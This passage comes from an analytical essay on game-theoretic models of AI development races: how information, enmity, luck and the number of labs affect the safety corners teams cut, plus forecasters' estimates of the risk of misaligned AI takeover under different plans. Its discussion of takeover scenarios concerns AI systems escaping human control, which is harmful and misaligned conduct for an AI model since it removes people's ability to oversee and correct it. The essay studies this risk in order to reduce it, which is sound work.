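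The teams stop cutting safety at some point because winning with an unsafe AI is not worthwhile. *Superintelligence 28 collaboration*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, makes this point about a similar model in the book. A team that won without taking any precautions would take over a world worth nothing, so it would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a more valuable one. The teams abandon all precautions only when μ is close to zero, so that capability hardly affects who wins.

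### When each team knows only its own strength

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability x wins if every rival is weaker, which happens with probability (x/μ)^(n − 1). The added danger from cutting safety by ε therefore lowers the team's expected payoff by ε(x/μ)^(n − 1). This loss is very small for a weak team, because the extra danger matters only if the team wins, and it probably won't.

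The benefit is harder to work out, because the rivals' safety also depends on their capability. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. By cutting ε, a team overtakes rivals that are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)x^(n − 2)/((1 − s′)μ^(n − 1)), and each extra win is again worth se. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and cancelling leaves:

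se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′)

The solution is a straight line, capped at complete safety:

s = x/(en − e + 1)

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, a team's safety is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.2 chooses a safety of 0.1, so in the unlikely event that it wins, a disaster is 90% likely. A team at the very top of the range chooses 0.5. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third and the risk of disaster is 66.7%. In general, the risk is:

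1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is less than en − e + 1

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)μ^n) otherwise

Unsurprisingly, weak teams gamble when they know they are weak. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in people. Participants tended to choose safety more often when they were ahead, although an unsafe choice endangered only the person who made it.

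Surprisingly, strong teams do not make up for the weak ones by taking extra care. Even the strongest possible team takes no more care than a team that knows nothing about its strength, and if e is below 1 it may take less. In the two-team example with e = 1, the strongest team is certain to win, so extra danger lowers its expected payoff twice as much as it would for a team with an even chance. But stronger rivals are also more careful, which squeezes the scores into half the range, so the strongest team's chance of winning would fall twice as fast if it added precautions. The two effects cancel, and its level of care stays at 0.5, the same as an uninformed team's.

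### When every team can see the others

In the public-information case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. If the leader's safety, s, is no greater than the gap, the second team cannot overtake it even by dropping every precaution. If s is greater, the second team can win by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, but its win would be worth no more than that. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if:

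s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the second team from overtaking, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap Δ is at least e. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive this result as a limiting case of a model that also includes luck. They also give the second team's safety as (1 − e) times the leader's.

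Suppose the top two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and e is 0.5. The gap is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the second team chooses 0.2. Both then score 0.4. If the leader chose a higher safety, the second team would win. The second team could also win by lowering its own safety, but it has no reason to, because that win would be worth less than 0.2 to it and the leader's win is already worth 0.2.

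If the two teams are exactly level, the leader takes no precautions and disaster is certain, while a leader that is far enough ahead takes complete precautions and still wins. Aschenbrenner's hope of spending part of a long lead on alignment follows the same logic, though a real leader might not use its lead this way.

The gap between the best two teams averages μ/(n + 1). If μ is no greater than e, the risk of disaster is therefore:

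1 − μ/(e(n + 1))

If μ is greater than e, some leaders have a bigger gap than they need for complete safety. The excess does not reduce the risk further, so the risk formula needs an added term, (μ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)μ^n).

### Why knowing more is usually more dangerous

The table applies the formulas to races with μ = 1.

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
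| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |

The model can show whether risk rises or falls when the race changes, but these percentages are not forecasts. They depend on a value of μ that nobody has measured, and on the assumption that complete precautions remove all danger, so haste causes every disaster in the model.

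The race is always at least as safe when teams don't know their own or one another's strength. An uninformed team can't tell whether it is weak or has a rival close behind, so it acts as an average team would. When teams know their own strength, weak teams cut safety and strong teams don't make up for it. When they also know one another's strength, the leader's safety averages at most μ/(e(n + 1)), which is less than the μ/(en) that uninformed teams would choose. The difference is largest when there are few teams. At e = 1, knowing one another's strength adds 16.7 percentage points of risk to a race between two teams, but only 3.3 points to a race between five.

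Whether public or private information is safer depends on e and μ. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, public information is safer, because in a quarter of two-team races the leader sees that it is more than 0.5 ahead and takes complete precautions. With private information at these values, no team feels secure enough to choose a safety level above two thirds.

As capability becomes more important, the order reverses and public information becomes the riskier case. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, the risk is 18.8% with private information and 22.9% with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when information is private, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ^n. When information is public, the race is dangerous if the second team is close behind the first, and the probability of that shrinks only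 in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams and e = 1, doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33.3% to 8.3% if information is private, but only from 41.7% to 22.9% if it is public.

The no-information case describes AI much less well now than it did in 2013. Evaluators can estimate how far apart the released models are, though laboratories still withhold their newest ones. The current race is probably somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases, and governments are unlikely to be able to return it to the no-information case.

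Teams still have some influence over what rivals learn. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could share more when capability matters little and enmity is low, and keep their knowledge secret when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They add that secrecy can hinder trust, and so the agreements that might end the race. The effect of sharing also depends on what the information is about. In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom warns that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could tighten the competition, but considers openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good. The race model gives no reason to withhold safety methods, because the harmful information in the model is about who is ahead.

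### Why more teams usually raise the risk

When nobody knows who is ahead, adding a fifth team makes the other four take fewer precautions. Each team is less likely to win, so its own lack of precautions is less likely to matter, but a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning by as much as before. At e = 1 and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, adding teams tends to put the second-place team closer to the leader. The average gap between the top two is a third of the capability range with two teams and a sixth with five, so the leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead.

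Under private information, however, adding teams can lower the risk. A team of a given strength takes less care when it has more rivals, but the winner of a larger race is likely to be stronger, and stronger teams take more care. Which effect is larger depends on μ. At e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 55.6% to 72.2% when μ = 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ = 5.

Despite this, Armstrong and colleagues advise encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the divided teams would somehow have to forget what they knew of each other's capabilities. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic instead started new teams. By the model's logic, a founder who expects to be a safer winner should also count the safety that other teams will give up because of the added competitor.

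### Enmity makes the race more dangerous

Lower enmity reduces the risk, or leaves it at zero, in every version of the model. For someone judging whether to race, a large premium is a reason to accept more danger. But if the contenders feel the same way, they cut more safety, which increases the danger.

This can happen even if the two sides are wrong about each other. Suppose a rival's safe win would really be half as good as each side thinks its own would be, so e should be 0.5, but bias leads both sides to see the rival's win as no better than a disaster. They then race as if e were 1. With no information and μ = 1, their misjudgement alone raises the risk from zero to 50%.

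Armstrong and colleagues think people can reduce enmity by building trust between countries and groups, sharing technology, forming joint projects or agreeing on common aims. They think μ is harder to change, since it depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Another way to reduce enmity is to make losing less bad. Bova and colleagues study the Windfall Clause, a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues in which AI companies promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits. If the winner has to give half its prize to causes that every team values as highly as its own victory, enmity falls by half. In the two-team race with μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when there is no information and reduces it from 66.7% to 41.7% when there is public information.

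Real teams would probably care less about the chosen causes, which would make the effect smaller. The winner might also break its promise, since a company that powerful could perhaps disrupt any lawsuit against it. And the model assumes that the winner can divide the prize. Countries could share the profits of advanced AI, but it is hard to see how they would share military dominance.

### The race does not change the winner

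In all three versions of the model, teams give up safety to improve their chances of winning, but in equilibrium no team improves its chances. The most capable team still wins, as it would if every team took complete precautions. When nobody knows who is ahead, all the teams cut safety equally, so their order stays the same and each of the n teams still has a 1/n chance. When teams know only their own strength, weaker teams cut safety more, but never enough to overtake a stronger one. When everyone's strength is public, the second team draws level with the leader but doesn't overtake it.

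The loss therefore falls on everyone. Averaged over all possible capabilities, Bova and colleagues show, each team's expected payoff is:

expected safety × (1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n)

Racing changes only the expected safety. For two teams with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if both take complete precautions and 0.25 in equilibrium. Even the likely loser would be better off without the race. In the earlier example with capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the leader would get 1 and the second team 0.5 if both took complete precautions, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in the race.

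They race anyway because a team gains by cutting safety if the other doesn't respond. Suppose the two teams with e = 1 and no information both start with complete precautions. If one cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 68%, and its payoff from 0.5 to 0.544. But the other team's best reply is to cut its own safety to about 0.69, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. The first team then has reason to cut again. Once neither can gain by cutting further, each again has a 50% chance of winning, and the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

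In the running example, racing raises the win chance from 60% to 75%, which justifies up to 7.7 percentage points of added catastrophe risk. If the rival responds as the model predicts, the win chance is still 60% after both speed up, so the break-even risk is 10%, the same as under restraint. Any added risk then makes the race worse for the preferred side than restraint by both, whatever that side's premium, as long as a safe win by the rival is no worse than catastrophe.

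That argument supports restraint by both sides, but not by one side alone. If one team returned to complete precautions while the other stayed at 0.5, its chance of winning would fall to 12.5% and its payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. The overall risk of disaster would fall only from 50% to about 44%, because the less careful team would now usually win. A team that cared only about avoiding disaster would still take complete precautions, but one with an enmity of 1 would not.

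To do better, the teams have to change their safety levels together. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements to leave the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous, but such an agreement can't enforce itself in their model, because each team chooses its safety level only once and can't punish a rival that cheats. In a later model that unfolds over time, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), racing by both sides is always an equilibrium, but joint restraint is also one under some conditions. Armstrong and colleagues added a condition to their 2016 abstract, which says the results point the way to safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

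## How the models' results change with their assumptions

In the basic model, each contender chooses its level of safety once, the contender with the highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. These assumptions don't quite hold for AI. Rivalry still lowers safety in most later models that change them, but whether a close race, better information or safer technology makes things worse depends on the specific assumptions.

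### Luck and information

In a real race the stronger side sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this with a contest function like the one that turned months of lead into a win chance:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

The lead is now the difference between two states' scores, and m is the decisiveness of the race. The winner is almost random if m is close to zero, but if m is very large, the state with the higher score almost always wins, as in the basic model.

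Luck makes contenders more careful, because a small cut in safety no longer buys a certain win. Take two states that are exactly level and know it. In the basic model they drop every precaution. With luck, a cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by εm/4, and each extra win is worth se. The cut costs ε/2, since the state would have won half the time anyway. Setting the two equal gives:

s = 2/(em), or 1 if that is smaller

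With e = 1, the risk of disaster is 90% at m = 20, 50% at m = 4 and zero at m = 2. Even at m = 2, a state that dropped every precaution would beat a fully careful equal 88% of the time, but it has no reason to drop them because its victory would end in disaster.

Luck also changes the effect of information. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. At that level, a lead worth a tenth of full precautions gives a 65% chance of winning. When m is lower, evenly matched states see that small cuts to precautions gain them little, and they quickly become more careful. States that know only their own strength respond more slowly. Knowing no state's strength, not even one's own, is still never more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

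Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* contains another argument against secrecy. According to Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for the two firms in its model to keep to a slower pace.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with past races. During the missile gap, unproven Soviet boasts backfired by prompting the United States to build faster. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not race. These cases do not test the model, and the missile case is mainly about how fast a state built weapons rather than how much safety it gave up.

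A race's decisiveness may also change over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments had become much more confident that effort would produce a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is why the Americans put speed ahead of safety. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

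The basic model also ignores the loser's precautions, although a follower could cause a disaster while testing its own system. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, safety in the two-team race with e = 1, μ = 1, no luck and no information falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. At this level of enmity, a team doesn't care about the danger it would add if it lost, because a safe win by its rival is worth nothing to it.

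### Waiting, learning and gambling

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let contenders wait until they understand a technology better. Two states start with different levels of knowledge, and in each period either may learn more. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that reaches the highest of the three levels of knowledge can deploy without risk. The payoffs are equivalent to those of the basic model with e below 1.

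A state that is behind may prefer a gamble to waiting. Suppose it is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, the attempt has a 50% chance of failing harmlessly, in which case it loses anyway, and a probability d of causing a disaster. Otherwise it wins. Waiting is worth 1 − e, and deploying is worth:

(0.5 − d) + 0.5(1 − e)

Deploying is better for the state if the risk of disaster, d, is less than half the enmity, e. At an enmity of 0.3 the state would accept a risk of up to 15%, and at 0.6 it would accept up to 30%.

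This simple case leaves out the leader's response, but enmity matters in the full model too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a laggard with moderate enmity, or with little capability, cuts corners on safety only if it catches up, which makes a close race more dangerous than an uneven one. A very hostile and fairly capable laggard cuts corners while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. So a long American lead might make the race safer if China accepted second place, but more dangerous if China became desperate. In the basic model with public information, by contrast, a wider gap never increases the danger.

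The leader may also deploy early to stop a reckless laggard from going first. This resembles the earlier argument for racing against a careless rival, except that here the leader's success may make the rival careless.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who fell behind took more risks. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move, and their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices. Governments and companies may behave differently from people in an idealised game, but the result makes it harder to assume that a laggard will give up.

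Safer technology can also make a race more dangerous, because contenders become more willing to deploy it. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy a weaker version. Cutting the risk per attempt from 21% to 19% can therefore raise the chance that the race ends in disaster.

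Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the overall risk. This point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states are already willing to deploy more dangerous technology. Where the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the safest one, so the risk among real states could be higher.

### When disaster costs only the careless

In the models discussed so far, a disaster ruins everyone. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that only the careless developer loses its winnings. One might expect this to stop the race to the bottom, since each developer bears the risk it creates.

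In their model, a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability d. Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, s times sooner, but each has only a 1 − d chance of keeping its share. If the prize is large and close, both do better by being careful when:

d > 1 − 1/s

However, a careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Developers in the model tend to imitate those who are doing better, and care spreads only if it pays against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. That requires a higher risk:

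d > 1 − 1/(3s)

If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, self-interest keeps developers careful. Between 33% and 78%, they cut safety even though they would all do better if nobody did. Below 33%, they all do better by being careless, so a rule requiring care would leave them worse off.

Making developers bear their own risk is therefore not enough to make them act safely unless the risk is very high. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when the contenders share the harm, which makes sense because a careful developer that loses a winner-takes-all race has little left for a disaster to destroy.

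The 33% threshold is based only on the developers' gains, and in the model a disaster takes away only their winnings, so the threshold doesn't show how much catastrophe risk is acceptable. If a disaster also killed people outside the race, carelessness could benefit every developer and still be terrible for the world.

If the prize is a long way off, developers care more about their income from each step, and carelessness spreads less. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be too careful, in that they would all gain from taking more risk.

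In Han's main model, any developer may face any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game but limits who competes with whom. Arranging developers on a grid, each with the same number of competitors, has almost no effect on how common carelessness is. But if a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few, carelessness becomes less common at nearly all the settings tested. This may apply to an industry with thousands of firms, but it gives little reason to expect less carelessness in a race between two countries or a few laboratories that all compete with one another.

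### When waiting seems to make nobody safer

Many people expect that a bad enough catastrophe would deter everyone from racing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not, once a race is under way. Suppose the rival will deploy its AI unless the preferred side deploys first, and the risk, r, is the same either way. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. Then:

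deploying = (1 − r) − rC

waiting = −rC

Deploying is better than waiting by 1 − r, where r is the probability of catastrophe. This holds however large the loss from catastrophe, C, is, because the preferred side suffers that loss whichever side causes it. If r is 20% and C is 9, deploying is worth −1 and waiting is worth −1.8. Tan calls the conditions in which contenders deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the loss from catastrophe increases.

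The break-even formula gives the same answer. With these payoffs the premium is 1/(1 + C), which is always positive, so racing that adds no risk is always worthwhile. If racing does add risk, the amount worth accepting depends heavily on C. Suppose the preferred side is certain to win if it races and certain to lose if it does not, and the risk under restraint is 20%. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 8 percentage points of risk when C is 9, or less than 0.8 points when C is 99.

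The argument depends on whether waiting would make anyone safer. It would if the delay gave researchers time to find flaws that both sides could fix, but not if the rival deployed an equally dangerous system at the same time. Tan also argues that smaller disasters, or "warning shots", will not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But a warning shot might convince both sides that haste adds more risk than they had thought, and this added risk does not cancel out of the calculation.

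Tan contrasts this with the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a high enough cost of misalignment can make joint restraint stable, and says that their model describes states that have not yet started racing. In Tan's model, sharing the prize, as in the Windfall Clause, or making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the harm could close the suicide region. Tan accepts that nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, but thinks the threat of liability might still deter careless deployment.

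### Three laboratories and a shared hazard

A model can estimate how much safer waiting would be only if it relates time to risk. Gan's model of competing companies does this for three laboratories during a takeoff, the period from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest.

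Danger comes both from using a powerful model and from training a stronger one whose properties are still unknown. Gan measures this danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. If the hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

Safety knowledge builds up, so a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. If the laboratories slow down, they know more when they reach each stage, but they also spend longer there. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, after allowing for both effects.

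A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Otherwise, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership that makes up half the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The function used earlier in the running example would multiply them by about 7.4, so luck matters more in Gan's contest.

At the racing pace, the value of a month is 8.3%: one more month of delay by all three laboratories would lower the total hazard by 0.083. That would cut a 75% probability of catastrophe by about two percentage points. A laboratory deciding alone would still refuse to wait. Waiting a month would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25% because its rewards would come later, and by another 2.5% because a rival would be more likely to win the prize. Only a third of the industry's hazard comes from its own systems, so its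 delay would remove only a third as much hazard as a delay by all three. It will therefore wait only if the value of a month is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

A common rule delays all the laboratories together, so none falls behind and the only loss is the 0.25% for each month of delay. The laboratories would therefore keep slowing down until another month reduced the risk of catastrophe by no more than that. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 6%. In a milder case, where racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

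The benefit is much smaller if the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months. In the 75% case, the risk then falls only to 47%. If just one laboratory adopts the slow pace while the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, the risk falls only to 57%.

### How much of the gap comes from the contest

In Gan's model, the laboratories race faster than a common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the shared hazard that its speed adds. The table shows the results for the 75% case without one or both of these causes.

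| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it once the laboratories already count all of the hazard they create closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger will give up an advantage, including a better chance at the prize, only for three times the hazard reduction required by a laboratory that counts all of the danger.

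Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. Its share falls to 44% in the milder case, so ignoring the shared hazard matters more there. Gan warns against reading these shares as estimates for the real industry.

More laboratories make the race faster. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 81% with four or five, because four or five laboratories spend everything outside the safety budget on capability research. Each laboratory in this comparison has its own computing power, so adding one also adds resources to the industry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead studies a fixed pool of resources. According to Gan, it finds that dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. A government that breaks up a large AI company might therefore increase the danger even if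 it adds no computing power to the race.

In Gan's model, as in the one by Stafford and colleagues, contenders respond to better safety by taking more risk. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their original pace, but they race faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord to have a limited effect, since it covers safety controls but not speed.

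If laboratories published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Letting rivals see who is ahead is different, and can make a race more dangerous. In practice, publication would fall well short of full and immediate disclosure, because laboratories could delay it or keep some findings secret. Foreign rivals could also use whatever the laboratories published.

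### Which numbers Gan assumes

Gan assumes that racing carries a 75% risk and that a takeoff lasts 18 months, taking both numbers from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest accounts for a large share of the gap partly because this method attributes to it whatever speed the other forces do not explain.

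The low risk under a common rule depends on another judgement from the same scenario, that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan uses this judgement to set how quickly safety research reduces danger. If safety research did not reduce danger at all, a longer takeoff would only mean more time exposed to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down. The 6% figure also depends on safety research continuing to reduce danger for almost six years, and on the danger ending when the takeoff does.

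If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes laboratories settle on a 50% research share. Delay then adds many months of exposure relative to the original takeoff, and a laboratory does better either by slowing almost to a halt or by racing as fast as it can. The median forecasts that Gan cites run from 9 to 18 months, so the calibration fails for part of that range. If the contest keeps its original strength instead, laboratories race at maximum speed in a takeoff of 9 or 12 months.

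The calibration also fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. At such a low risk, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even without a contest. Both failures mean that the assumed speed does not fit the other assumptions, not that competition has stopped rewarding speed.

Gan's most useful idea for someone deciding whether to race is the value of a month, which can be compared with the running example. In that example, racing raises the average value of an outcome without catastrophe from 0.8 to 0.875. This justifies increasing total hazard by up to ln(0.875/0.8), or about 0.09, whatever the risk under restraint. If racing saves 4.2 months, it breaks even when a month is worth about 2.1%.

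Gan's value of 8.3% is well above 2.1%, and the 1.7% in the milder case is slightly below it. In the model, the value of a month of delay is proportional to the total hazard, so it reaches 2.1% when the full-speed risk is about 30%. A judge would therefore favour racing if they put that risk at 10%, but not if they put it at 50%. Earlier, the overall level of danger had little effect on how much added risk a judge should accept, but here it largely determines how much risk haste adds. The comparison is rough because Gan's figures describe a delay by all three laboratories, while the running example assumes that the rival does not respond.

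### Which assumptions anyone can check

The table lists how each assumption affects the risk, and what evidence could help a judge choose between them.

| Assumption | Effect on risk | Measurable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Luck can beat capability | Usually lowers it | How often followers overtake leaders, though the record in AI is short |
| Rivals know each other's capability, not just their own | Raises it if small leads usually decide the race, and otherwise tends to lower it | Tests of released models, but not of those kept private |
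| The loser's system can also cause disaster | Raises it | Accidents at laboratories that are behind |
| The laggard is capable and very hostile | Makes an uneven race more dangerous than a close one | Experiments on people who fall behind, and a rival's conduct when it is losing |
| The technology becomes safer | Can raise it at first, because contenders deploy sooner | Whether developers speed up after safety improves |
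| Disaster costs only the careless developer | Hardly changes how contenders behave | Who suffers in real incidents; the hack of Hugging Face harmed an outside company |
| A few developers have many competitors and most have few | Lowers it | Which firms compete in which markets |
| More laboratories join the race | Raises it in Gan's main cases | The number of laboratories near the frontier and their computing power |
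| The rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway | Removes the safety benefit of waiting | A rival's plans and safety tests, both largely secret |
| Safety knowledge grows with time | Lowers the risk of a slower takeoff, if it outweighs the longer exposure | Almost none; Gan's rate comes from a scenario |

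## Estimates of the risk that haste adds

Nobody can directly measure how much danger haste adds, because the AI race happens only once. Some forecasters have estimated the chance of catastrophe for each of several ways of handling the race, from a long slowdown to a sprint. The difference between two of these estimates is the added risk that someone weighing the tradeoff has to compare with the break-even formula.

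### Risk under different plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans. Each requires less political will than the one before it and leaves less time for safety work:

- Plan A: countries cooperate closely, and developers have about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly.
- Plan B: the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
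- Plan C: the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on preventing misalignment.
- Plan D: the company as a whole does little, and a small team inside it works on safety with limited computing power.
- Plan E: almost nobody makes an effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, but few decision-makers will choose between those two. He advises people who want to reduce the risk to work mainly on Plans C and D, where a few months or a small team might change the outcome.

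Greenblatt later co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement by Eli Lifland, another of its authors, compares that course with the alternatives, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the results. The plans are labeled with letters similar to Greenblatt's, but they are different plans. Takeoff here runs from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors give each plan of happening.

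| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's programme to gain time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation, with no sabotage | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
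| D: a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

These are Lifland's medians, and they assume that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

Lifland also estimates the chance of a great future at 42% under Plan A and 10% under Plan D. If a takeover rules out a great future, then 58% of the outcomes without a takeover would be great under Plan A, compared with 40% under Plan D. So in his view racing makes a takeover more likely and also makes the other outcomes worse. The break-even formula counts only the increased chance of a takeover.

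Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, is more hopeful about Plan A than Lifland but still puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%. In 80,000 Hours' interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but says the alternatives are worse. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current race conditions. The difference between his two estimates is therefore 35 percentage points or more.

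Gan's figures of 75% risk at full speed and 40% under a strict safety regime come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). The 40% figure is for a scenario in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company runs, the US government caps that risk, and the United States stays ahead of China. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says that the speed of a takeoff and the difficulty of alignment are both highly uncertain.

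### Why the overall probability of doom is the wrong number

In surveys, experts usually give a much lower probability of doom from AI than the AI Futures Project does for a race. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, gives a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%. Individual answers range from below 1% to 99%, and the very high ones raise the mean.

But a judge choosing between racing and restraint needs a risk estimate for each. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 30% under racing and 28% under restraint, while another puts it at 12% and 2%. If both think the two policies are equally likely, their overall probabilities of doom are 29% and 7%. With the running example's premium and win chances, the first forecaster should favour racing despite the higher overall figure, because racing adds only 2 points of risk and up to 6.2 would be acceptable. The second should favour restraint, because racing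 adds 10 points and only 8.4 would be acceptable.

An overall risk estimate also depends on what the forecaster expects governments and companies to do. A forecaster who stops expecting an agreement with China will raise their estimate, even if they have learned nothing new about how dangerous either policy is. For this sort of reason, AI Impacts separates best guesses from conditional estimates in its table of published figures. The figures also cover different events and periods. Joseph Carlsmith's 5% from 2021, for instance, is for an existential catastrophe by 2070.

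Haste cannot add more risk than racing carries in total, so a low enough overall figure can still settle the question. In the running example, the break-even risk would be 8.6% even if restraint were perfectly safe, so anyone who puts the risk under racing below 8.6% should race. The survey median of 5% might not be low enough, because it is an overall figure. An expert who thinks racing and restraint equally likely, and restraint perfectly safe, would reach an overall 5% by putting the risk under racing at 10%, and should therefore favour restraint.

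This ambiguity disappears when the estimates are much lower. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all of them experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. Even if the sceptics thought that there was only a one in ten chance of a race, and that a catastrophe could happen only in a race, their estimate of the risk under racing would be 1.2%. In the running example, the sceptics should therefore race, however much restraint could reduce that risk.

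The study cannot show how common either view is, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed. Good forecasters also build their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and that experience may not help much with an event that has never happened. But the forecasters' scepticism is a reason not to treat the AI Futures Project's figures as the consensus of informed people.

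### What separates one plan from another

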